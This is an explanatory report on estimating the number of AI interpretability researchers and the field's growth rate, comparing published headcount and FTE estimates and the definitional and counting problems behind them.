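# How many people work on AI interpretability, and how fast the field has grown

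## What interpretability research is and who counts as doing it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour by studying the model itself, especially its internal workings. Most of these models are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a sentence into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers, called parameters, that the network ends up with. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), and interpretability researchers try to find out what it learned.

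It is hard to establish how many people do this work and how fast their number has grown. Governments count researchers through national surveys, but the notes to UNESCO's *Goal 9* indicators list breakdowns only by sector, field of science, sex and age, and interpretability is far too small to appear as a field of its own. Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers either. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 range from "perhaps 50" full-time positions to "potentially hundreds" of people. The lower estimate comes from *Circuits Updates* (2024) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the higher one from an interview by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The estimates come from different years and also count different things, so comparing them requires knowing what each one counts.

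### What the researchers do

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that researchers can see every parameter in a neural network and every activation, meaning the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. But they don't know what the numbers mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as a cycle. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the proposal. When a test fails, they revise the proposal or break the network up differently.

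A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may answer "Austin" because it first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or merely because it learned an association between the two city names. The answer alone doesn't show which. In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, and reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that they could see an internal step where the model represents "Texas". They could also manipulate that step. A pattern can appear alongside an answer without helping to produce it, and researchers can only find out whether it does by changing the pattern and observing the effect.

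### Why people want the number

Anthropic published its 2024 estimate to help people considering careers in the field. Its own team had 17 members, about a third of the 50 positions it thought existed, so a newcomer's prospects depended in good part on one employer's hiring plans. Laboratories also have an interest in such estimates, since they recruit from the same small pool of people.

No single count of interpretability researchers is correct for every use. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given out millions in grants for this research. A funder wants to know whether the next grant will add a researcher to the field or only hire one away from another job, and for that the number of people able to supervise beginners may matter more than the total. A job-seeker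 mainly cares about the number of paid posts.

### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field concerned with identifying the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. Both of the estimates above are for this part, so how it is defined matters a good deal. Barez and colleagues require that the research engage with the model's internals and that it support causal claims through interventions, such as switching off a component or overwriting its activations.

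SHAP and LIME, which score how much each feature of an input influenced an output, do not count as mechanistic interpretability because they do not show the computation in between. Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not count either, because they test only outputs. Probes are a borderline case. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. On its own, it shows only that the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues accept probing as mechanistic once researchers use what the probe found to intervene on the model.

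Other specialists define the field differently. For Sharkey and colleagues, mechanistic work studies how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas an older line of research studies why a model made one particular decision. They include what they call concept-based interpretability, in which researchers start from a human concept and look for the parts of the network that match it, often with probes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires, among other things, that an explanation follow the process from end to end and be open to disproof. This definition deliberately separates mechanistic from concept-based work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a literature review, includes papers on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its activations, and excludes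 studies that only perturb a black box. A researcher whose work is training probes therefore counts as part of the field for Sharkey and colleagues, counts under certain conditions for Barez and colleagues, and probably does not count under the stricter 2025 definition.

These are at least disagreements about method. Saphra and Wiegreffe show that people also use the word to refer to a social group. They distinguish four uses:

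- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights (another name for most of its parameters) and activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that grew up under the name "mechanistic interpretability".
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, particularly on language models.

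A definition even narrower than the technical one requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude much of the field's best-known early work. For example, induction heads are components that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed "A" earlier. They account for only one stage of the process and don't explain how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern.

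Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image models. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. Among people who studied images, this was a real difference in method. Researchers in natural language processing, however, were already tying the behaviour of language models to particular components, and had run a workshop on the subject, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. When the mechanistic researchers turned to language models in 2021, they were a separate community with methods similar to those already in use. Many came from outside the discipline, drawn by arguments that AI might threaten human survival, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops.

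After that the technical boundary became hard to defend. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to Nanda's 2022 guide, which classed activation patching as mechanistic but the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Language researchers then began to adopt the label themselves, as students were asking for it and funders were paying for it.

This makes growth hard to measure, because a count based on the label can rise when people rename what they already do. Conference organisers have also loosened their definitions. The 2024 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) referred to reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms humans can understand. A year later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at the NeurIPS conference invited any paper that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive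 view" of what would qualify. For ICML 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", a description that covers much of machine learning.

A team can also keep its name while its work changes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that its scope now "includes much non-mech interp work". Counting by team name would include all of its members, while counting by recent work might leave some out.

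### Motives and jobs

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish the mechanistic approach by its ambition to reverse engineer whole networks and its strong motivation towards AI safety. Some counts cover only technical AI safety, meaning scientific and engineering work to stop AI systems causing serious unintended harm. But motive is a poor test of who counts as an interpretability researcher, because a linguist who studies how a model represents grammar may run the same experiments as a safety researcher, and many people have more than one reason for their work. Barez and colleagues name scientific curiosity and discovery as reasons besides safety. Nanda's example of discovery is a project that extracted a strategic concept from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught it to grandmasters.

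A definition without the safety test also covers the analysis of language models for its own sake. If it doesn't require looking inside the model either, it also covers explainable AI, an older and larger field that explains model decisions, often for users or regulators. SHAP and LIME are standard tools in that field.

Any headcount also depends on whose job counts as research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments use as their standard for research statistics, defines researchers as professionals "engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". It classifies people by their tasks, regardless of job title, degree or seniority. Doctoral students engaged in research count as researchers, and so do managers who plan the scientific side of other people's projects. Technicians, who might write programs or run experiments under a researcher's direction, are a separate category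 of research personnel. An engineer on an interpretability team could be either a researcher or a technician. Volunteers who contribute appreciably count as external personnel.

The manual is less useful for deciding whether to count people who use interpretability tools for other purposes. Locatello (2026) gave an invited talk on one such use, *Mechanistic interpretability to interpret scientific data*, at an ICML workshop in July 2026. A biologist who examines a model's internals to learn about proteins is clearly doing research with the field's methods, but whether to count that biologist as an interpretability researcher is a matter of choice.

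### Three definitions and five invented people

Three definitions cover most of these choices.

- **Narrow:** people in full-time posts devoted to mechanistic interpretability, by Barez and colleagues' two tests. Engineers in such posts are included.
- **Middle:** everyone who spends at least a tenth of a working year on research into the internals of trained models, whatever their community or motive. This adds students, supervisors, part-timers and volunteers.
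- **Wide:** the middle group, plus people in explainable AI and people who use interpretability tools to study something else.

The result also depends on whether the unit is headcount or full-time equivalents (FTEs). Headcount is the number of people, whatever share of their time they give. One FTE is the work of one person working full time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. The OECD calculates FTE by dividing the hours a person spends on research by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. In one of its examples, an employee on a 40% contract spends 60% of that time on research for half the year. This employee adds one person to the headcount but 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE. The OECD advises checking whether anyone below 0.1 FTE contributes enough to include.

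The five people in this table are invented.

| Invented person | FTE on this work | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher who traces and tests computations inside a language model | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctoral student who trains probes to study grammar, and also teaches | 0.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Professor who supervises the student's research | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
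| Bank employee who develops ways to explain loan decisions to a regulator | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Biologist who uses interpretability tools to learn about proteins | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total headcount** | | **1** | **3** | **5** |
| **Total FTE** | | **1.0** | **2.0** | **3.3** |

Depending on the definition, the headcount for the same five people is one, three or five. The full-time equivalent varies less, from 1.0 to 3.3, because the wider definitions include people who do the work part-time. The real ratios could be quite different, since they depend on how many students, professors and biologists there are for each company researcher.

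### Stock, flow and growth

Double counting means counting one person more than once. Suppose the doctoral student spends half the year as a visitor at the company, and both the university and the company list the student. Adding up the lists gives a middle headcount of four, from three people. The OECD warns that a headcount built this way is a sum of jobs. FTE is safer, provided each organisation reports only the time it received, because no one can supply more than one FTE in a year. The same error occurs when someone adds up the contributors to several papers or research agendas (lines of work with shared methods or aims).

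A field's stock is the number of people in it at one moment, and its flow is the number who enter or leave during a period. If a field starts the year with 200 people, 80 join and 30 leave, the stock at the end is 250, but 280 different people worked in it at some point that year. The OECD prefers a count at a fixed date. Graduates of a training programme count as entering the field only if they go on to work in it, and they raise the stock only if they outnumber the people leaving.

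To compare stocks from different years, researchers use the compound annual growth rate. If the field has N1 people at first and N2 people t years later, the growth rate g is

g = (N2 / N1)^(1/t) − 1

and at a constant rate the number doubles every

ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a field that grows from 100 people to 225 in two years, N2/N1 is 2.25 and its square root is 1.5, so g is 0.5, or 50% a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.405, about 1.7 years.

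A counter who misses the same fraction of people both times still gets the right growth rate, because the fraction cancels in N2/N1, but the effect of changing the definition does not cancel. Suppose that none of the five invented people leave and nobody joins them for two years, so the true growth is zero. A counter who uses the narrow definition at the start and the middle one at the end counts one person and then three. The formula then gives growth of 73% a year and a doubling time of about 15 months.

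## Estimates by researchers who know the field

There is no register of interpretability researchers, so the obvious alternative is to ask someone who works in the field. Senior people in a small field probably know most of the teams, including some that publish little. But few of them have put an estimate in writing, and estimates from the same year can differ by a factor of two.

### "A handful" in 2020

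Estimates from 2020 to 2022 are hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a later recollection. In September 2025 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced Neel Nanda as someone who had helped mechanistic interpretability grow from "probably a handful of people" five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". Wiblin is an interviewer, not an interpretability researcher, so the remark is second-hand. Nanda didn't dispute the numbers, but that is weak evidence that he agreed with them, since guests rarely correct figures in a compliment.

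In a written summary of the interview, Wiblin left out "probably" and "potentially" and wrote that the field had gone from a handful of researchers to hundreds. Anyone who reads only the summary could easily mistake a loose remark for a count. Introducing Nanda in a second 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin spoke of "hundreds of people contributing". Being involved, contributing and being a researcher are different thresholds, although Wiblin probably meant nothing by the change of wording.

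"A handful" is believable for 2020 if it counts only people who used the label, which was new that year. It is implausibly low for the middle definition, which also includes the language researchers from the BlackBoxNLP workshop.

### 80 FTEs, then 50 positions

Numerical estimates appear from late 2023. That November, a writer at Arb, a research organisation, published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), an index of safety research compiled without funding. One entry covers attempts to reconstruct everything a model has learned, circuit by circuit, where a circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation. The entry lists "80?" full-time equivalents working on this at Anthropic, Apollo, DeepMind, OpenAI and "various smaller orgs".

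In April 2024, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in all of mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them at Anthropic. The estimate appeared in a note about job openings, in a bulletin of early results that the team asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The note doesn't list the other employers or explain which positions qualify, so nobody outside the team can check the total. But the team knew its own 17 exactly and had to guess only the other 33 or so. If that guess was off by 10 in either direction, the total would be between 40 and 60.

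The field almost certainly didn't shrink between the two estimates, although the later figure is more than a third lower than the one from five months earlier. Anthropic described the field as growing quite quickly, and had hired 10 interpretability staff during 2023. Part of the gap is probably because Anthropic counted full-time positions, whereas an FTE figure can also include the part-time work of students, supervisors and volunteers.

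The estimate of 80 also looks high compared with other figures in the 2023 review. Arb estimated that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had 14 FTEs in total and that Google DeepMind had about 40 safety researchers. Both groups also did plenty of other work. If half of those people worked on interpretability, they and Anthropic's 17 would total 44. OpenAI and the smaller organisations would then have needed another 36, about twice as many as Anthropic had. That is possible, but the writer hadn't tried to count carefully, and suggested "low confidence" even in the remark that the area "probably has its share of people by now".

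### How Arb made its reviews

Arb Research repeated the exercise in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). All three reviews are organised by research agenda. A typical entry summarises the agenda's aims, lists some of its people, recent papers, critics and funders, and estimates its FTEs.

Arb itself calls its reviews "shallow." The reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover, and they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. Staffing is one of roughly ten items in an entry, so in most cases they can't have spent more than a few minutes on it.

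The sources also changed. In 2023 the writer used public documents or private correspondence where possible, and expected the result to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. For 2024 and 2025 the team used only public information, and warned that this would make its results inaccurate by an unknown amount. This loses much of the advantage of asking insiders, who know about unpublished work, but the team recovered some of it by asking for comments. In 2025, ten friends in AI safety read the draft, and Arb then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

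Corrections of this kind work well for small agendas, where each researcher knows how many people are involved. After the 2024 review came out, a researcher whose group studies the theory of agents wrote that the group's correct figure was 2, averaged over the year, and Arb updated the entry. Nobody has the same direct knowledge of an entry that covers 100 or more people at companies, universities and non-profits.

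A more worrying correction to the 2025 edition came from a commenter at AE Studio, a company with its own entry, who pointed out that the three papers under its name had invented titles, although the links led to real work. One listed critique didn't seem to exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder. Arb had used language models to extract details from papers and said it had watched the results closely. The entry now lists real papers and has nothing to do with interpretability. The errors were in titles, not staff numbers, but they show that some details were published unchecked.

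Arb also searched more widely each year. The reviews contain about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, which the team explains by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." Readers can't tell from the totals how much of the increase comes from each. In 2023 the writer included any agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, and did not seek out academics who don't describe their work as alignment. For 2024 the team also searched conferences and preprints. In 2025 it collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers.

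Even the widest of these searches would miss a linguist who trains probes to study grammar and never mentions safety. All three reviews therefore undercount the field under the middle definition, which includes researchers regardless of motive. The undercount was probably largest in 2023.

### Why 80, 100+ and 100–200 are not a series

Each of the three reviews has one entry that appears to cover the main part of mechanistic interpretability. These entries seem comparable because they come from the same organisation and use the same unit.

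| Review | What the entry covers | Estimated FTEs | Sparse autoencoder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Complete circuit-level reconstruction of what a model has learned | "80?" | In the same entry |
| 2024 | Reverse engineering in general, as a catch-all | 100+ | Also has its own entry, 10–50 |
| 2025 | Finding circuits and testing their causal effects | 100–200 | Also has its own entry, 50–100 |

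The 2023 and 2024 entries use definitions that don't match. Taken literally, the 2023 entry covers only people who want a complete reconstruction, but in the 2024 review the team wrote that most research of this bottom-up kind does not aim for one. So either the 2023 figure included many people who didn't fit its description, or the 2024 entry covers a different group. The team also warned that the 2024 entry overlaps heavily with neighbouring entries.

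Sparse autoencoders also make the 2023 and 2025 figures harder to compare. Researchers train these small networks to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time, hoping that each feature represents one recognisable concept. They became one of the field's most popular tools after 2023. The 2023 review includes early results of this kind in the 80-person entry, whereas in 2025 the topic has its own entry of 50–100 FTEs.

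Adding those people back makes the apparent growth much faster. Without them, going from 80 to 100–200 in two years means growth of 12% to 58% a year. If the sparse autoencoder entry belongs in the comparison, the 2025 range becomes 150–300 and the growth becomes 37% to 94% a year. Neither growth range accounts for uncertainty in the original 80.

A few entries cover roughly the same work in 2023 and 2024 because each describes a single organisation. Arb put the interpretability work of EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community, at about 12 FTEs plus some 50 part-time volunteers in 2023, and at 6 a year later. Timaeus, which studies how structure develops in a network during training, went from 10 to "10+?". A start-up selling an interpretability tool was listed at 5, then 1–10. None of these shows clear growth over a year in which the main entry went from 80 to more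 than 100. These three small groups are the only like-for-like comparisons in the first two reviews, but they are weak evidence about the companies doing most of the hiring.

Arb Research changed its categories again in 2025, replacing its top-level division between understanding models and controlling them with one between white-box work, which looks inside a model, and black-box work, which doesn't. Such changes can affect the counts. For example, activation engineering, which includes the work on steering vectors, appeared twice in 2023, with about 15 FTEs under interpretability and about 20 under control. The two entries shared some names and had the same list of papers. In 2025 it has a single entry, of 20–100. Arb also split and merged other agendas, and describes its categories as specific to the year.

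### Adding up the white-box entries for 2025

The 2025 review covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. Its white-box section has the most detailed breakdown of interpretability staff in any of the three reviews, with FTE estimates for 14 entries.

| Entry | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Find circuits and test their causal effects | 100–200 |
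| Sparse coding | Split activations into separate features, mainly with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find patterns in activations that match a concept such as deception, and watch for them | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Alter activations to steer the output | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | Trace a behaviour back to particular training examples | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to specific safety problems | 30–60 |
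| Other interpretability | Work that fits no other entry | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Read out what a model represents as true, even when its answer is false | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Representation geometry | Study the shapes that a model's representations form | 10–50 |
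| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 |
| Causal abstractions | Match a network to a simpler causal model | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | Connect machine learning with human learning | 4 |
| **Sum** | | **384–934** |

Arb Research did not publish this sum, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate of the field. Its upper end exceeds the total for all of technical AI safety in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which is about 600 FTEs, based on a list of organisations. That total may be too low, but interpretability can't be larger than the field that contains it unless the two counts differ greatly in whom they include.

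The total would be as low as 384 or as high as 934 only if all 14 guesses were off in the same direction, each at the end of its range. The errors are probably not independent, because one team made all the guesses from public sources. If it overlooked unpublished work at companies in one entry, it probably did so in the others too. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would be 659 plus or minus 87, or about 570 to 750. This calculation takes half the width of each range as its error and combines the errors in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares.

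Overlap between entries matters more. Arb says that people and work can appear in several places, but doesn't say whether it divided those people's time between entries. That seems unlikely, given that it spent two hours per entry and gave ranges as loose as 10–50. A researcher active in three agendas probably counts as about one FTE in each. If so, the sum has to be divided by the average number of entries each person appears in.

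| Average entries per person | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no overlap) | 384 | 934 |
| 1.23 (the average among people whom Arb names) | about 310 | about 760 |
| 2 | 192 | 467 |
| 3 | 128 | 311 |

The figure of 1.23 comes from dividing the 125 names of individuals in the entries' 14 lists by the 102 different people they belong to. Nanda appears in five entries and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in three, but 85 of the 102 people appear only once.

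This must underestimate the overlap, since the lists give only "some names". Nanda isn't on the list for sparse coding, for example, despite co-authoring two of the papers there. One post about uses for deception probes appears under three entries. An average of two therefore seems reasonable, at least for established researchers. An average of three is harder to believe for the whole field, because a doctoral student usually has one project at a time. Whatever the average, the total can't be smaller than the largest single entry, so if Arb is right about reverse engineering, there were at least 100 FTEs.

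The clearest duplication is between "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, which have the same ten names and the same range of 30–60. The ten include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Both make sense under "other", where Arb lists a piece by each of them, but neither wrote anything listed under "pragmatic". That entry's three publications have 47 different authors, whose names are on the review's website under *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). Only three of the ten are among them: Nanda, Been Kim and Sam Marks.

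Arb most likely split one entry into two late in the process and left the same names and range in both. The Google DeepMind paper arguing for a pragmatic approach came out in December 2025, just as Arb was finishing, and the description of "other" interpretability still includes the suggestion "Or be 'pragmatic'." Removing one of the two entries lowers the sum to 354–874.

A stricter definition of interpretability would exclude three more entries. Data attribution concerns the training data at least as much as the model's internals, the entry on human learning is only loosely connected with interpretability, and some lie detectors use only a model's outputs. Removing these three entries and the duplicate reduces the sum to 310–760, which is still a smaller reduction than halving the total for overlap.

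Dividing the same work into finer categories can make a field appear to grow. The five interpretability entries with a number in the 2023 review, including Timaeus, add up to about 122 FTEs, so the 2025 sum is between three and eight times as large. Arb Research thinks technical AI safety as a whole is growing by around 20% a year, which would turn 122 into about 176 in two years. Interpretability may well have grown faster than the rest, but a researcher counted once in 2023, in the main entry, could be counted three times in 2025 simply because the team had described the work in more detail.

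### Whether the guesses support one another

These estimates are not independent, so their similarity is less reassuring. For 2024 the team started with its list from the year before, and in 2025 it used the previous list again when drafting its categories. An old figure can easily become the starting point for a new one. Nanda commented on the 2023 and 2025 reviews and was also the guest Wiblin introduced with the phrase "potentially hundreds". The similarity between "hundreds" and the overlap-adjusted range of roughly 190 to 470 may partly reflect the same people talking to each other.

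Arb wrote "100+" eight months after Anthropic wrote 50, and there is no sign that anyone copied Anthropic's figure. Hiring explains some of the difference, since Anthropic expected to expand its team substantially that year, but the catch-all entry probably explains more.

Anthropic's estimate is better for counting paid posts, because its team was recruiting for those posts, knew a third of them first-hand, and had reason to notice competitors. Arb's reviews are better for seeing what kinds of work exist, and they include academics and small groups that a company might overlook when estimating the job market.

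The reviews are much less useful for tracking year-to-year growth. Many of the ranges are so wide that an agenda could grow from 15 people to 45 and still be listed as "10–50". In four of the 14 white-box entries for 2025, the upper end is five times the lower. The figures are also a year old, since they run only to November 2025.

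## Headcounts built from lists of organisations

Counting by organisation avoids much of the double counting that makes Arb's agendas hard to add up, because most researchers have only one employer. It also produces a list that anyone can check row by row. Stephen McAleese has counted the AI safety field this way twice, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Neither count is specifically about interpretability, but the second puts every organisation in a category, so readers can add up the interpretability rows separately.

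### How the method works

1. List every known organisation that does technical AI safety research. University groups count as organisations, and so do a few researchers who work alone.
2. Note the year each one began and, if it no longer exists, the year it closed.
3. Give each organisation a single category, such as "interpretability", "evals" (testing what models can do) or "LLM safety" (the safety of large language models).
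4. Estimate how many FTEs work on technical safety there.
5. Add up the organisations active in each year and fit a curve to the yearly totals.

The fourth step involves the most judgement. For the 2025 count, McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profile and recent output, then made what McAleese called "an intuitive guess". For the 2022 count, McAleese used similar sources, asked staff at some organisations directly, and for a few organisations counted the different people who wrote their posts and papers.

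In 2022 McAleese estimated a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess for each organisation's headcount. The best guesses for technical research add up to 277, which McAleese rounded to 300, and the published range is 99 to 558. That range is too wide, like the sum of Arb's ranges, because its ends are the sums of all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 200 to 370.

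The largest row in the 2022 list is "Other", a group of 80 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. McAleese found them among the authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work. McAleese first counted the forum's authors as a separate group, until a reader pointed out that four or five of the most prominent ones already worked for organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up about six months of authors one by one. Double counting is therefore possible with this method too, but it is much easier to find and fix.

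McAleese's 2022 definition of AI safety covers only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so the count, like Arb's reviews, misses people who study models for other reasons. But McAleese does count engineers and analysts as researchers.

### From 300 to 604

By 2025 the list had grown to 70 organisations with 629 FTEs. Three had closed, which left 67 organisations and 604 FTEs. An exponential curve fitted best, with FTEs growing by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate the field doubles about every 3.6 years.

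The curve from the 2022 analysis had implied 484 FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new count. The higher count could reflect McAleese's longer list as well as faster growth in the field. About 20 entries in the 2025 table, with around 140 FTEs between them, have a founding year of 2022 or earlier but no row of their own in the 2022 list. Some of their people were probably among the 80 "Other" researchers. The rest were already working on safety in 2022, but McAleese hadn't found them yet.

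The "Other" row has no equivalent in 2025. Growth from 277 to 604 in three years is 30% a year, but leaving out the 80 people in that row lowers the starting point to 197 and raises the growth rate to 45% a year. None of these rates measures only how fast people joined the field.

In late 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Its earlier estimate was 300, and 80,000 Hours attributed the rise to a better estimate, not to an increase in the number of researchers.

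The 400 combines three estimates. The first was made by going through the organisations in a database called AI Watch and guessing how many of each one's staff worked directly on the problem. The second adapted figures by Gavin Leech that allowed for relevant work in university computer science. The third was McAleese's list with small changes. For technical research, the estimates were 196, 580 and 267 FTEs, and their geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 312.

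McAleese's 277 and the 312 are not independent, because one was used to calculate the other. The spread among three counts of the same field in the same year is more informative. They ranged from 196 to 580, and the one that made an allowance for academics was by far the highest.

### The ten interpretability organisations

The 2025 table puts ten organisations under interpretability.

| Organisation | Founding year in the table | FTEs in 2025 |
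|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

McAleese didn't publish this total of 122, which is about a fifth of the 604 FTEs in technical AI safety. Anthropic and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, account for 69 of the 122, or 57%, so the total depends heavily on the guesses for those two companies.

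Arb's estimate for reverse engineering alone was 100–200 FTEs in the same year, and its white-box entries total roughly 190–470 after an adjustment for overlap. McAleese's figure of 122 is low by comparison, partly because the table lists only two university groups under interpretability. The language researchers in the BlackBoxNLP workshop work at many more universities.

### One category per organisation

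Putting an organisation in a single category works well for Timaeus or Goodfire, where nearly everyone does interpretability, but badly for a large company with several kinds of safety research.

McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability. But Anthropic lists separate research teams for interpretability, alignment, societal impacts and testing what models could do in areas such as cybersecurity. In 2025 it also announced a Safeguards Research Team to work on jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring, and named ten members. McAleese told a reader that the figures for laboratories covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. If so, at least those ten people should have been counted in another category.

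At other organisations the error goes the opposite way:

- **Google DeepMind** has 30 FTEs under "Misc technical AI safety research" and none under interpretability. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe language model interpretability as one of the main areas of its safety team.
- **OpenAI** has 15 FTEs under "LLM safety". In MATS's *Dan Mossing*, a profile on the website of a training programme for safety researchers, Mossing mentions leading OpenAI's interpretability team.
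- **EleutherAI** has 5 FTEs, also under "LLM safety". The staff page of EleutherAI names three people on its interpretability team.
- **Apollo Research** has 19 FTEs under "evals", although Arb's 2023 review named Apollo among the organisations trying to reconstruct models circuit by circuit.

A rough correction for this raises the total from 122 to 130. It removes ten people from Anthropic's count and adds EleutherAI's three and 15 from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, assuming that a third of the safety staff at those two companies work on interpretability. The one-third share is invented and Apollo is left out, but the errors in the count could plausibly come close to cancelling. That would be luck, because nothing in the method makes them cancel, and they might not cancel in another year.

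The interpretability rows in McAleese's table add up to zero for 2020, because the oldest of the ten organisations they cover dates from 2021. OpenAI already had researchers doing interpretability work in 2020, but the table gives each organisation the same category for its whole existence, so those researchers appear under "LLM safety", if at all.

### The growth rate depends on an assumption

Each row has one FTE figure, for 2025. McAleese had no record of how many people worked at each organisation in earlier years, and had to make an assumption about those numbers to draw a curve.

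In the 2025 analysis, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. Anthropic has 40 FTEs in 2025, so it also gets 40 in 2021, the year it began. The earlier analysis used a different assumption. As McAleese later described it, each organisation started with one FTE and grew in a straight line. An organisation that began in year f and has N FTEs in 2025 would then have had

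1 + (N − 1) × (y − f) / (2025 − f)

FTEs in year y. For Anthropic in 2022 this is 1 + 39 × 1/4, or 10.75. (The 2022 analysis itself describes the growth as starting from zero, which makes the early numbers slightly smaller still.)

Applied to the ten interpretability organisations, the two assumptions give very different histories.

| Year | Present size from the start | One FTE at first, then straight-line growth |
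|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |
| **Annual growth, 2022–2025** | **29%** | **112%** |
| **Doubling time** | **2.7 years** | **11 months** |

Both columns use the same ten organisations and end at the same total, yet one growth rate is almost four times the other.

The first column also stays at 122 from 2024 to 2025, which can't be right for a field that was hiring. The count assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so hiring by existing teams never shows up as growth. The total rises only when a new organisation appears, and none of the ten began in 2025. The assumption also makes earlier totals too high. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. One reader of the 2025 analysis remembered at most 30 people in the whole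 field in 2015, whereas McAleese's curve had about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave this assumption as the reason.

Straight-line growth has the opposite problem, because it gives the groups led by David Bau and Max Tegmark one person each in 2022. That is very unlikely if an established professor turned to this work that year with students already in place, but fairly reasonable if the group hired its first member then.

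### Checking the assumptions against known numbers

Anthropic is the only one of the ten organisations with some independent evidence about its past size. Its interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024 and hired 10 during 2023, so it can't have had more than about seven members at the start of 2023 unless several people had left since. For that date, the first assumption gives Anthropic 40 FTEs and the second about 11.

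That comparison is slightly off, since the 40 seems to include safety staff outside the interpretability team. McAleese's list from 2022 is a better match, because it also covers all of Anthropic's safety researchers. McAleese estimated that there were 15, with low confidence and a range of 5 to 40. So the straight-line figure of 11 is somewhat too low, and 40 is at the top of McAleese's range.

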